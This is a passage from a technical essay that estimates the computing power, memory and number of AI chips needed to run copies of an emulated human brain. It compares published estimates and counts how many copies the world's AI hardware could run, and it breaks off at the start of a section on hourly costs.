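The candidate that needs the least computation is *spike-timing-dependent plasticity*, the rule under which a synapse strengthens or weakens depending on the order in which its two neurons spike. The program applies this rule only when a spike occurs. At 100 operations per spike and one spike per second, this takes 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 5% of the event-driven total. Slower processes, such as the growth of new synapses or the rescaling of a neuron's synapses to keep its activity stable, need an update at most once a second and take similarly little computation.

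Simple timing rules fail to reproduce some laboratory results, such as how plasticity depends on the frequency of spikes or on bursts, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Rules that track the calcium flowing into the receiving side of the synapse do better. Calcium changes continuously, so the program can't simply wait for the next spike to update the synapse.

The appendix to the LessWrong post estimates that tracking calcium at every 0.1-millisecond step would double the arithmetic per synapse in a clock-driven simulation. This implies about 8 operations per calcium update. Applying that cost to the event-driven model gives these totals, all at one spike per second and without overheads:

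| Long-term plasticity included | FLOP/s |
| --- | --- |
| none | 3.1 × 10^17 |
| spike timing | 3.3 × 10^17 |
| spike timing, and calcium at 100 updates per second | 4.7 × 10^17 |
| spike timing, and calcium at 1,000 updates per second | 1.7 × 10^18 |
| spike timing, and calcium at 10,000 updates per second | 1.4 × 10^19 |

Calcium in a synapse takes about 1 millisecond to rise and 10 to 100 milliseconds to decay. A hundred updates per second can follow the decay but not the rise. If the rise matters, simulating learning multiplies the computing requirement by about five. If calcium needs the full 10,000 updates per second, event-driven simulation saves only about half of the roughly 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s that a clock-driven program with the same calcium updates would take. A program might avoid some of this computation by tracking calcium closely only at recently active synapses, but the appendix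 doesn't estimate the savings.

The post itself doubles the clock-driven total to about 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s to allow for plasticity, divides by 10 to 50 for event-driven simulation, and halves the result because chips work about twice as fast with 16-bit numbers. Its final range is 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 "effective" FLOP/s. The halving doesn't remove any operations, though. Without it, the range is 6 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18, which fits the middle rows of the table once overheads are included.

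The appendix's central figure, 6 × 10^17, has already been halved to account for 16-bit numbers. The appendix then divides it by the H100's 16-bit speed and gets about 5,000 chips. This counts the gain from 16-bit numbers twice, and the correct answer is closer to 10,000. The mistake doesn't affect the post's final estimate of the hardware per copy, because that estimate is based on memory, which requires more chips than the arithmetic does.

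Neuromodulators might add little computation because they act slowly. Tracking 300 of them in each of the detailed model's 430 billion compartments, once a second and at 10 operations each, would take about 10^15 FLOP/s, less than 1% of the total. The roadmap's figure for chemical concentrations is much larger because it assumes tracking them in far more compartments and 10,000 times a second. Leaving neuromodulators out probably affects a copy's behaviour more than the amount of computation it needs.

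### Matching a brain's performance

A much lower figure, 10^15 FLOP/s, often appears in discussions of brains and computers. It comes from Joe Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He gave a less than 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

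Carlsmith used four methods:

- The *mechanistic* method adds up the operations needed to model the brain's signalling well enough for the tasks it performs. He took 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses per second and 1 to 100 operations for each, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.
- The *functional* method finds a program that does the same job as one part of the brain, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales up its cost to the whole brain.
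- The *limit* method uses physics. Erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy, so a brain running on 20 watts at body temperature can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. This caps the FLOP/s too, if each operation in the brain's computation erases at least one bit.
- The *communication* method starts from how much information the brain can move between its parts. Carlsmith considered it promising but didn't get a firm number from it.

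The mechanistic method closely resembles the event-driven count above. In the detailed model, 1.7 × 10^14 spikes arrive at synapses per second and each uses 100 operations, so the synapses alone need 1.7 × 10^16 operations per second, which is within Carlsmith's range. The model's total is higher mainly because it also solves the Hodgkin–Huxley equations for every neuron 10,000 times a second. Someone who only wants the brain's abilities can replace those equations with anything that works equally well.

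An emulation mostly lacks that freedom. A program that recognises faces as well as a particular person does can use a completely different method, and it needn't remember whose faces that person has seen or make the same mistakes. The functional method relies on this freedom, since the programs it uses for comparison don't model the cells they replace. An emulation has to start from the synapses in one person's brain and update them by rules that preserve that person's memories and habits. Some of the detail will surely turn out to be unnecessary, but the modellers have to find out which before they can drop it.

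Carlsmith's figure could still describe a later stage, when people compress emulations into networks that need less computing. djbinder cites it as a sign, not proof, that such savings are possible. But the figure is too low for C, the computing that one of the first copies needs. Using it would give about 300 times as many copies as the detailed model does if the synapses are event-driven, and 14,000 times as many if they are clock-driven.

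Two older figures have the same limitation. AI Impacts cites the engineer Eric Drexler, who compared AI programs with the parts of the brain that do similar tasks and put the brain's basic functional capacity below 10^15 FLOP/s. AI Impacts also made its own estimate, based on how often signals cross connections in the brain, which it put at between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 times a second. Multiplying that by the arithmetic supercomputers do for each connection they follow in a standard test gives 9 × 10^15 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This assumes that brains have the same ratio of arithmetic to communication, which AI Impacts hadn't investigated, and the result describes a computer with brain-like communication, not the operations in any brain model.

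In a 2023 talk summarised by the Foresight Institute, Michael Andregg, who founded the optical-computing company Fathom Radiant, split the requirements for running a human brain into memory, interconnects and processors. He suggested that running one may be easier than people assume if a circuit-level simulation is enough, but he thought that estimates often overlook communication. He put the price of networking equipment at ten dollars per gigabit per second.

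### The estimates compared

The event-driven rows assume an average of one spike per second unless they give a range of firing rates. The table also includes two of the roadmap's levels for comparison.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | What it assumes | What it omits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, level 4 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, updated every millisecond | ion channels, compartments |
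| Sandberg and Bostrom, level 5 | 10^21 to 10^23 | 10,000 compartments per neuron | chemical concentrations |
| Simpler 2025 model, clock-driven | 9 × 10^17 to 9 × 10^18 | integrate-and-fire neurons, 1,000 to 10,000 steps per second | ion channels, compartments, all plasticity, neuromodulators, glia |
| Simpler 2025 model, event-driven | 2 × 10^16 or less | at most 100 operations per spike at each synapse | the same, and overheads |
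| Detailed 2025 model, clock-driven | 1.4 × 10^19 | five compartments per neuron, 170 trillion synapses | long-term plasticity, neuromodulators, glia |
| Detailed 2025 model, event-driven | 3 × 10^17 to 1.3 × 10^18 | 0.5 to 4 spikes per second, synapses up to 15 times slower | long-term plasticity, neuromodulators, glia |
| Detailed 2025 model, event-driven, with learning | 5 × 10^17 to 1.7 × 10^18 | calcium updates 100 to 1,000 times a second | neuromodulators, glia, overheads |
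| The LessWrong post, without the 16-bit adjustment | 6 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 | plasticity doubles the cost, event-driven updating saves 10 to 50 times | neuromodulators, glia |
| Carlsmith | 10^15 | software that performs tasks as well as a brain | whatever the tasks don't need, including one person's memories |
| Drexler | below 10^15 | AI programs and brain regions do comparable work | the same |
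| AI Impacts, from communication | 9 × 10^15 to 3.4 × 10^17 | brains have the same ratio of arithmetic to communication as supercomputers | any model of neurons or synapses |

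## Memory, data movement and running speed

The FLOP/s figures so far count only arithmetic. A brain simulation does only a few operations on each number it fetches, so its processors spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for spikes from other chips. In the record run on LineShine, Feng and colleagues sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s on hardware with a theoretical peak of 2.2 × 10^18, or about 1% of the peak. A machine with ten times the FLOP/s that one copy needs could therefore still fail to run that copy in real time.

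### Processing power has outgrown memory

Bandwidth is the rate at which data can move between a chip and its memory, or between chips (over the *interconnect*). The first column below shows the growth rates given by Zanichelli and colleagues, and the second extends them to ten years.

| | Growth every two years | Growth in ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peak operations per second | 3 times | 243 times |
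| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 times | 10 times |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 1.4 times | 5 times |

Memory capacity has also lagged behind processing power. In 2004 Japan's Earth Simulator had 4.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s and 10 terabytes of memory. El Capitan, an American supercomputer from 2024, has 42,400 times the processing power but only 540 times the memory.

Engineers call this gap the *memory wall*. Cremonesi and colleagues (2020, cited by Zanichelli and colleagues) found that memory bandwidth and interconnect delays were key bottlenecks for every type of neuron simulation they studied. If the trend continues, estimates based on FLOP/s will overstate the number of copies by more with each hardware generation.

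### The hardware for one copy

In the detailed model from the previous section, each synapse has three changing numbers and a label for the neuron it leads to. These four values take 4 bytes each, or 16 bytes per synapse, so 170 trillion synapses need 2.7 petabytes (2,700 terabytes). The neurons add only a few terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing the synapses takes 34,000 chips.

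A clock-driven program has to read all of this data 10,000 times per second of brain time. Running in real time would therefore mean reading 27 exabytes (27,000 petabytes) a second, not counting writes. An H100 can read about 3 terabytes a second, so this would take 9 million chips. Each chip needs 27 milliseconds to read its full memory once, but a time step lasts 0.1 milliseconds, so the 34,000 chips would run about 270 times slower than real time. Even if the program could use each synapse's data for ten steps after fetching it, real time would take 900,000 chips, compared with about 209,000 for the arithmetic alone.

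Event-driven updating cuts the traffic by a factor of 2,500, to 11 petabytes a second, assuming each neuron spikes once per second and each update moves about 64 bytes. The number of chips then depends mainly on how much memory the synapses take up. Simulating learning roughly doubles that memory, because each synapse needs extra variables, such as its calcium level and traces of recent spikes. Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 offsets part of this increase.

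| Stored for each synapse | Bytes | Total (petabytes) | H100s to hold it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No learning, 32-bit numbers | 16 | 2.7 | 34,000 |
| Learning, 32-bit numbers | 32 | 5.4 | 68,000 |
| Learning, mostly 16-bit numbers | about 21 | 3.5 | 44,000 |
| Learning variables in 32 bits, the rest in 16 | 26 | 4.4 | 55,000 |

The upper end of the estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents per copy is the third row's figure, rounded down. It isn't very pessimistic, because learning consists of many tiny changes that could be lost to rounding in 16-bit numbers, which have about three significant digits. The fourth row may be more realistic.

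Existing software needs about as much memory as the fourth row. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) fitted 2.53 billion synapses on each graphics chip with 64 gigabytes of memory, or 25 bytes per synapse. At that density, 170 trillion synapses would fill the memory of 54,000 H100s. The number of chips needed is also proportional to the number of synapses, so with 10^15 synapses, the top of the usual range, even the third row would rise to about 260,000 chips.

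However, not all of the memory has to be the fast kind built into an H100. Each LineShine node has 64 gigabytes of fast memory and 512 gigabytes of ordinary memory. The human-sized network needed at least 4,608 nodes, which together have 2.7 petabytes of memory, including only 0.3 petabytes of fast memory. Because few synapses are active at any moment, an emulation could also keep many of them in slower memory and use fewer chips, though it would run more slowly. El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of memory, all of it fast, which would hold one copy at 3.5 or 4.4 petabytes. Similarly, the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, wrote in May 2026 that a human emulation would take on the order of an entire data centre.

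### Leaving out weak synapses

The lower figures, 10,000 and 20,000 chips, depend on *pruning*, which means deleting the weakest synapses from the model. Synaptic strengths are very unequal, with many weak synapses and a few strong ones, so a modeller might be able to remove a large share of them without much effect. Starting from 3.5 petabytes, the estimate's three cases come out as follows:

| Synapses deleted | Memory (petabytes) | H100s to hold it | Rounded in the estimate to |
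| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 3.5 | 44,000 | 40,000 |
| 43% | 2 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| 71% | 1 | 12,500 | 10,000 |

A scan could probably show which synapses to delete. Holler and colleagues (2021), cited by Zanichelli and colleagues, recorded from synapses in mouse cortex and then imaged them with an electron microscope. They found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength.

But nobody has tested pruning on a biophysical model of a brain, and there are reasons to doubt it would be harmless. A neuron responds to the sum of thousands of inputs, so weak synapses may have a large combined effect even if each has very little. Strengthening the remaining synapses could restore the average input, but not the information about which of the deleted ones would have been active. Pruning could also affect learning, because a synapse that is weak today might have become strong later, so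 a pruned copy could behave like the original for an hour and still learn differently over a year.

The obvious way to test pruning is to run the same brain with and without it and compare the two, which requires enough hardware for the unpruned version. Emulations of small animals could provide early evidence. But the first human brain emulation will probably need 40,000 H100-equivalents or more, and the savings from pruning will come later, if at all.

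### How fast one copy can run

Each time step depends on the one before, so a program can't work on several steps at once. To run at s times real time, it has to finish every 0.1-millisecond step in 100/s microseconds.

With 20,000 chips, each chip simulates 4.3 million neurons. Updating them takes 345 operations per neuron, or 1.5 billion per chip. An H100 can do this in 11 microseconds with 16-bit numbers if it reaches its peak speed.

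| Speed | Time for each step (microseconds) | Left after updating the neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| real time | 100 | 89 |
| 5 × real time | 20 | 9 |
| 10 × real time | 10 | none |
| 100 × real time | 1 | none |

This is why the estimated ceiling is about five times real time. The remaining 9 microseconds have to cover the synapses and any communication that the program can't do in the background. At 100 times real time, the network would be too slow even if arithmetic took no time, because a single hop on LineShine's network takes 1.07 microseconds.

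Even five times real time looks optimistic. Neurons close to their firing threshold may need 32-bit numbers. If all the updates used them, the updates would take 22 microseconds and limit the speed to 4.5 times real time, and at that speed there would be no time left for synapses.

Memory bandwidth is probably a tighter limit, even though event-driven updating makes it a much smaller problem. An H100 filled with synapses of 21 bytes each holds about 3.9 billion of them. At one spike per second and 64 bytes per update, updating them in real time takes 250 gigabytes a second, or 8% of the chip's bandwidth. But programs with scattered memory accesses like these typically get only 10 to 30% of the rated bandwidth, which would allow between 1.2 and 3.6 times real time. If neurons fire four times a second on average, the maximum speed drops to between 0.3 and 0.9 times real time. Pruning doesn't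 raise this speed, because a pruned brain is stored on fewer chips that are just as full.

Communication between chips is difficult mainly because the messages are small. In Feng and colleagues' simulation, the average message was 357 bytes. Network links approach their full speed only with packets of several kilobytes, so sending each message separately would have used only about 4% of the available bandwidth. Their program bundles messages going the same way and relays them through intermediate nodes.

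The program also uses the time that spikes take to travel along nerve fibres. In this network, a spike is due an average of 76 steps after it is fired, so it can cross the machine while the processors do other work. Combining this with sending each process only the spikes it needs improved performance by 59% to 262% over standard communication routines. However, some spikes are due on the next step, so the program can't hide all of the communication delay.

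### More speed or more copies

When 20,000 chips run one copy in real time, they spend only 11 of every 100 microseconds updating neurons. The copy fills their memory, so the spare time can only be used to run that copy faster, as far as memory bandwidth and the network allow.

Owners of more than those 20,000 chips can load another copy onto the extra chips or spread the first copy more thinly, so that each chip updates fewer neurons and synapses. Spreading it raises the speed limits set by arithmetic and memory bandwidth in proportion to the number of chips, but the network delay stays about the same. The table shows the effect for two assumed network times per step, leaving out the memory bandwidth limit.

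| H100s | Speed of one copy, 9 microseconds of network time | Speed of one copy, 2 microseconds | Separate copies they could hold instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | 4.9 × real time | 7.5 × | 1 |
| 40,000 | 6.8 × | 13 × | 2 |
| 80,000 | 8.4 × | 21 × | 4 |
| 160,000 | 9.6 × | 29 × | 8 |

If the network takes 9 microseconds per step, a copy could never exceed 11 times real time, however many chips it had. One copy using all 160,000 chips would run only about twice as fast as a copy using an eighth of them. Splitting the chips among eight copies would let each run at 4.9 times real time, and together they would live through four times as much time as the single copy. Extra speed is still worthwhile if one mind has to finish a long piece of work quickly. But once the network takes up most of each step, additional hardware is useful almost only for running more copies.

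Feng and colleagues found the same pattern in their LineShine tests. The whole-brain network ran about 3.8 times faster on 18,432 nodes than on 4,608, a fourfold increase in hardware. A network half the size scaled well up to 9,216 nodes, but doubling the nodes again made it only about 1.5 times faster, because the processors no longer had enough work to keep them busy during communication.

### Simulations that have run

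The estimates so far are for a program that nobody has written. The table lists the largest comparable simulations, none of which reproduces a particular brain. The last column gives the FLOP/s achieved for two runs whose descriptions don't include a speed relative to real time.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Hardware | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-sized cerebellum, K computer, 2021 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | integrate-and-fire | 82,944 nodes | 1/578 of real time |
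| Digital Twin Brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | integrate-and-fire | 14,012 graphics chips | 1/65 to 1/119 |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | biophysical | 145,728 nodes | 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s |
| Macaque visual areas, JUSUF cluster, 2025 | 4.1 million | 24 billion | single-compartment | 32 graphics chips | 1/15 |
| Human-sized brain, LineShine, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | integrate-and-fire | 18,432 nodes | 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s |

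The Digital Twin Brain, by Lu and colleagues (2024), is the most useful comparison because it has as many neurons as a human brain and a published speed. Its wiring, like the LineShine network's, came from imaging too coarse to show synapses. Lu and colleagues adjusted its parameters until its activity resembled a person's functional MRI signals, which track blood flow instead of individual spikes. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the correlation between the two reached 0.75 across the cortex. Very different sets of synapses could produce the same blood flow, so a good match is only weak evidence that the model has that person's memories.

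The Digital Twin Brain also used much less memory than an emulation would. Its chips had 16 gigabytes each, or 4.7 bytes per synapse, while the detailed model uses 16 bytes per synapse even without learning. Golosio and colleagues explain that the program doesn't store information about individual synapses.

The simulation's speed gives a rough check on the estimates above. It ran at average firing rates of 7, 15 and 30 spikes per second. Assuming it ran fastest at the lowest rate and slowest at the highest, each chip handled between 0.4 and 0.9 billion synaptic updates per second of wall-clock time. A full H100 would have to handle 3.9 billion to run an emulation in real time at one spike per second, and nearly 20 billion to run it at five times that speed. The H100 is much faster than the chips used in the simulation, so real time seems plausible with good software. To reach five times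 real time, each chip would have to handle more than twenty times as many updates per second as the simulation's chips did, while running a model that is harder to simulate.

Simulating neurons in more detail takes far more hardware. The Fugaku simulation had about 62 neurons on each node, while LineShine had 4.7 million. The machines differ, and the Fugaku team may have used more nodes than it needed, but those differences can't account for most of the 75,000-fold gap. At 62 neurons per node, a human brain would take 1.4 billion nodes.

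A simulation on JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, may be next. Futurism's *Computer Brain* reported that a team led by the neurophysicist Markus Diesmann had shown that it could run a network the size of the human cerebral cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. The underlying work by Golosio and colleagues is good evidence that the network would fit in JUPITER's memory, but not that it would run at a useful speed. Their largest run had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses on 1,024 graphics chips of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer. To estimate what larger networks would require, they had four chips each build their share of one without running it, then extrapolated to JUPITER. The connections in the test network are also random, and the team has yet to develop efficient ways to load a complete connectome from a file, which an emulation would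 need.

### Neuromorphic hardware

*Neuromorphic* chips are mostly event-driven and place memory next to the circuits that update neurons, which reduces the time and energy needed to move data. They can be very fast on small networks. A model of a small patch of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons, has become a standard test for such hardware. *Constructive community race* (2025), a paper on this model, cites one system that ran it 20 times faster than real time. The model is small enough that its spikes don't have to cross a machine the size of a data centre.

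The largest neuromorphic systems are far too small for a human brain, and synapse capacity limits them more than neuron capacity. Intel's Hala Point has room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 such systems would have enough neurons for a human brain, but holding the brain's 170 trillion synapses would take about 1,300. IBM's TrueNorth chip from 2014 holds 256 million synapses, so a brain would need more than 660,000 of them. These counts assume that the chips can represent synapses in as much detail as an emulation needs.

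Newer designs compute inside the memory itself. *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* (Chik, 2026) describes a chip that stores data and calculates in a single memory array. Its developers say it can model complex brain structures in real time. Such a chip could greatly reduce the bandwidth problem. It would reduce the hardware needed per copy only if it also stored synapses more densely or more cheaply than an H100, which a speed comparison with a graphics chip doesn't measure.

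## How many copies the existing stock of hardware could run

If somebody finished a scan and a working model of a human brain today, in December 2026, the number of copies that could run would depend on H, the world's stock of suitable hardware; f, the share of it that its owners made available; and the computing power each copy needs. Most of the suitable hardware is AI chips, which analysts track closely enough to know H to within a factor of two or three. The computing power per copy is far less certain, so it makes sense to fix H at one round number and vary the other two.

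### The world's AI chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of them were in operation. The stock had tripled in a year. *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled* (Cottier 2026) gives a world total of 20.2 million for the end of March 2026. That suggests chips take about three months to go from sale to use. Epoch AI assumes the same delay in the *Methodology* for its data-centre research.

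The capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from about six in 2023. Extending the 2025 figures at that rate gives total sales of 42 million by the end of September 2026 and 53 million by the end of December. If hardware starts running three months after it is sold, about 42 million should be running at the end of the year.

Epoch AI's data on individual sites gives a similar total. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to track 99 AI data centres, whose computing equipment can together draw 15.7 gigawatts. On 3 December, it estimated that these sites had 46% of the world's running AI capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The five largest sites have about 1.1 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, and older sites probably have fewer. At 1 to 1.1 million per gigawatt, the world total is 34 to 37 million H100-equivalents,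 or about 20 to 57 million across the 90% interval. This isn't an independent check, because Epoch AI calculates the 46% from its own sales data.

The hardware figures in the most detailed published count of emulations come from *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The project based them on chip production capacity and trends in chip efficiency, and so far they have been quite accurate. The last two columns extend Epoch AI's figures beyond 2025 at the same growth rate.

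| End of year | *AI 2027* forecast (millions) | Running (millions) | Sold (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 18 | 16 | 20 |
| 2026 | 40 | 42 | 53 |
| 2027 | 100 | 108 | 137 |

Today's stock is therefore roughly forty million, not counting ordinary processors, scientific supercomputers such as LineShine, or the chips of smaller manufacturers.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines an H100-equivalent by peak 8-bit operations per second, regardless of a chip's memory or its speed at other kinds of arithmetic. One of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. Chip designers have put most of their effort into 8-bit and 16-bit matrix arithmetic, which a brain simulation can't use, so a newer chip probably supplies less usable arithmetic per H100-equivalent than an H100 does.

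The stock's memory may be improving faster than its arithmetic. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the stock's capacity for running AI agents grew much faster than its 8-bit arithmetic, which grew 2.6 times. Li's index also includes memory and communication between chips, which emulations depend on heavily. But AI models use memory in a much more orderly way than brain simulations do, so the gain for emulations could be smaller. The counts below assume that each H100-equivalent has the memory and ordinary arithmetic of a real H100.

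### Copies at a given number of chips each

The central estimate from the previous section is 20,000 H100-equivalents per copy, set by the memory needed to hold the synapses. At that rate, the world's stock of 40 million H100-equivalents could run 2,000 copies if every AI chip were used for emulations, or 20 if 1% were. The stock forecast for the end of 2025 could run 900 copies or 9 on the same assumptions, and the stock forecast for the end of 2027 could run 5,000 or 50.

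| H100-equivalents per copy | What it assumes | Copies on all 40 million | Copies on 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 71% of synapses deleted | 4,000 | 40 |
| 20,000 | 43% deleted | 2,000 | 20 |
| 40,000 | none deleted, mostly 16-bit numbers | 1,000 | 10 |
| 55,000 | none deleted, learning variables in 32 bits | 730 | 7 |
| 260,000 | 10^15 synapses, mostly 16-bit numbers | 150 | 1 |

Nobody has shown that a brain model still works after losing 43% of its synapses, so the rows for 40,000 and 55,000 chips are a better guide to a first emulation. In those rows, 1% of the stock could run 7 to 10 copies.

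One per cent of the existing stock is 400,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the capacity of the largest known AI data centre. Renting that much hardware at $2 per chip-hour would cost $7 billion a year. Funding for brain emulation is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. Thirty million dollars would pay to run one copy for about a month at the central estimate.

On the other hand, very few people would have to agree to run emulations on this hardware. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough to run about 31 copies at 55,000 each. Location would also matter if governments got involved. About 72% of the AI computing sold since 2022 has gone to the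 United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the whole stock is divided in those proportions, it could run about 520 copies in the United States and 70 in China at the same rate.

### The same stock at other costs per brain

An H100 can do 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, so 40 million of them supply 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. At 80 gigabytes each, they have 3.2 million terabytes of fast memory. The next table divides these totals by the compute and memory requirements per copy from earlier sections and shows the lower result.

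| Model | FLOP/s per copy | Copies the arithmetic allows | Terabytes per copy | Copies the memory allows | Lower of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roadmap level 3 | 10^15 | 2.7 million | 50 | 64,000 | 64,000 |
| Roadmap level 4, as printed | 10^18 | 2,700 | 8,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Roadmap level 4, with 10^15 synapses in both columns | 10^19 | 270 | 8,000 | 400 | 270 |
| Detailed 2025 model, clock-driven | 1.4 × 10^19 | 190 | 2,700 | 1,200 | 190 |
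| Detailed 2025 model, event-driven, with learning | 1.7 × 10^18 | 1,600 | 4,400 | 730 | 730 |
| Roadmap level 5, as printed | 10^22 | 0.3 | 10,000 | 320 | 0.3 |
| Roadmap level 6 | 10^25 | 0.0003 | 1 million | 3 | 0.0003 |

Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s would also allow 2.7 million copies if computing speed were the only limit, but it isn't an estimate for emulations and comes with no memory figure. Even the coarse level 3 model, which requires the same computing speed and only 50 terabytes of memory per copy, would be limited by memory to 64,000 copies.

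At level 4, the memory limit reduces the printed count from 2,700 copies to 400. Much of that reduction arises because the roadmap uses different synapse counts for arithmetic and memory. If both estimates use 10^15 synapses, arithmetic is the tighter limit, at 270 copies. If both use 164 trillion, the stock could run about 1,600 copies.

The clock-driven count of 190 copies leaves out memory bandwidth. With bandwidth included, each copy needs 9 million chips, or 900,000 with good reuse of data, and the world's stock would run between 4 and 44 copies. Event-driven updating raises that to several hundred, a bigger gain than a comparison based on arithmetic alone would show.

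### Fitting copies into data centres

The chips that run one copy in real time have to be close together, because some spikes must arrive by the next time step. A signal takes about 50 microseconds to cross 10 kilometres of optical fibre, which is half of a 0.1-millisecond step. Dividing the computing power of the world's whole stock of chips by the computing power one copy needs does not account for this limit on distance.

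This hardly matters for an event-driven copy. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.475 million H100-equivalents, enough for 26 copies at 55,000 each. The five largest sites together have 4.85 million, enough for 85 copies if none is split between sites. A much smaller data centre drawing 60 megawatts could probably run one.

How chips are divided among sites matters a great deal for copies that need more hardware. A clock-driven copy needs 900,000 chips even with good reuse of data, and only two known sites have that many: Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Each could run one copy, for a total of two, whereas dividing the world's stock of chips by 900,000 gives 44.

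If an emulation needs level 5 detail, no site today could run a single copy in real time, even if the scan and the model already existed. Colossus 2 supplies about 10^20 FLOP/s of ordinary arithmetic, and level 5 needs an estimated 10^21 to 10^23 (see earlier sections). A copy there would run between a tenth and a thousandth as fast as a living brain, although the site has enough memory to hold eleven copies.

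### One cluster, counted several ways

Published claims about how many brains a computer could run often differ only in what their authors count. Colossus 1, the largest AI data centre in the world in September 2024, had 100,000 H100-equivalents at the time, according to Epoch AI. The table shows six ways of counting how many copies of the detailed 2025 model it could run, assuming 100,000 actual H100s.

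| What is counted | The cluster has | One copy needs | Copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peak 8-bit matrix arithmetic | 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s | 1.4 × 10^19 | 14 |
| Peak 16-bit matrix arithmetic | 10^20 FLOP/s | 1.4 × 10^19 | 7 |
| Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, clock-driven | 6.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s | 1.4 × 10^19 | 0.5 |
| Memory bandwidth, clock-driven | 0.3 exabytes a second | 27 | 0.01 |
| Chips needed for memory, event-driven, 43% of synapses deleted | 100,000 chips | 20,000 | 5 |
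| Chips needed for memory, event-driven, all synapses kept | 100,000 chips | 55,000 | 1.8 |

For the same brain model and hardware, the estimate falls from seven copies to half a copy when it excludes matrix arithmetic, which a brain simulation can't use. Bandwidth limits lower it further, to a hundredth of a copy.

Event-driven updating removes both problems and leaves memory as the limit. The figure of five copies depends on deleting synapses and on rounding 25,000 chips per copy down to 20,000. Without the rounding, the figure is four. If the first emulation keeps all its synapses, a cluster like Colossus 1 could run one copy and would have most of the memory needed for a second.

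### The 2008 price forecasts against today's prices

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the year when a million dollars would buy the hardware for each level of emulation. Eighteen years later, one of their two price trends has proved much more accurate than the other.

In Epoch AI's cost model, servers and networking cost $26 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. A gigawatt powers about a million H100-equivalents, so each costs about $26,000 and a million dollars buys about 38. Under the roadmap's commodity trend, a million dollars would buy 10^15 FLOP/s in 2023, increasing tenfold every 6.4 years. Under its supercomputer trend, with the dates corrected for the actual price of the Roadrunner machine, a million dollars would buy 10^18 FLOP/s in 2026.

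| | FLOP/s for $1 million in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Roadmap, commodity trend | 2.9 × 10^15 |
| Roadmap, supercomputer trend, corrected | 10^18 |
| AI hardware, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic | 2.6 × 10^15 |
| AI hardware, peak 16-bit matrix arithmetic | 3.8 × 10^16 |
| AI hardware, peak 8-bit matrix arithmetic | 7.6 × 10^16 |

The commodity forecast is almost exactly right for the arithmetic that a brain simulation can use, though partly by luck. If the newest chips supply only half as much ordinary arithmetic per H100-equivalent as an H100 does, the forecast is about two years too early, which is still very good for a projection made in 2008. The supercomputer forecast was too optimistic by a factor of nearly 400 for ordinary arithmetic, and by a factor of 13 even for the 8-bit operations that chip designers have worked hardest to improve.

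The roadmap's later dates for a million-dollar emulation (2042 for level 4 and 2068 for level 5) are therefore more credible than its earlier ones. The 10^18 FLOP/s it lists for level 4 costs about $390 million at today's prices. Under its commodity trend, a billion-dollar project would have reached that level in 2023, and a billion dollars now buys 2.6 times that many FLOP/s.

Sandberg and Bostrom expected a million dollars to buy enough memory for level 4 by 2019, but that forecast failed. A million dollars of AI hardware in 2026 comes with about 3 terabytes of fast memory, and by their count level 4 needs 8,000. Buying that much in the form of H100s would cost $2.6 billion, nearly seven times the price of the hardware needed for the arithmetic. Ordinary memory is cheaper and could hold many of the idle synapses, so the true gap is smaller. Still, contrary to the roadmap's prediction, memory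 has clearly not become affordable before processing power.

### The cost of an hour

Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour, so running a copy on 20,000 of them costs $40,000 an hour, or $350 million a year. A senior professional costs an employer about $200 an hour. The last two columns compare the cost of an hour of the copy's experience with that figure.

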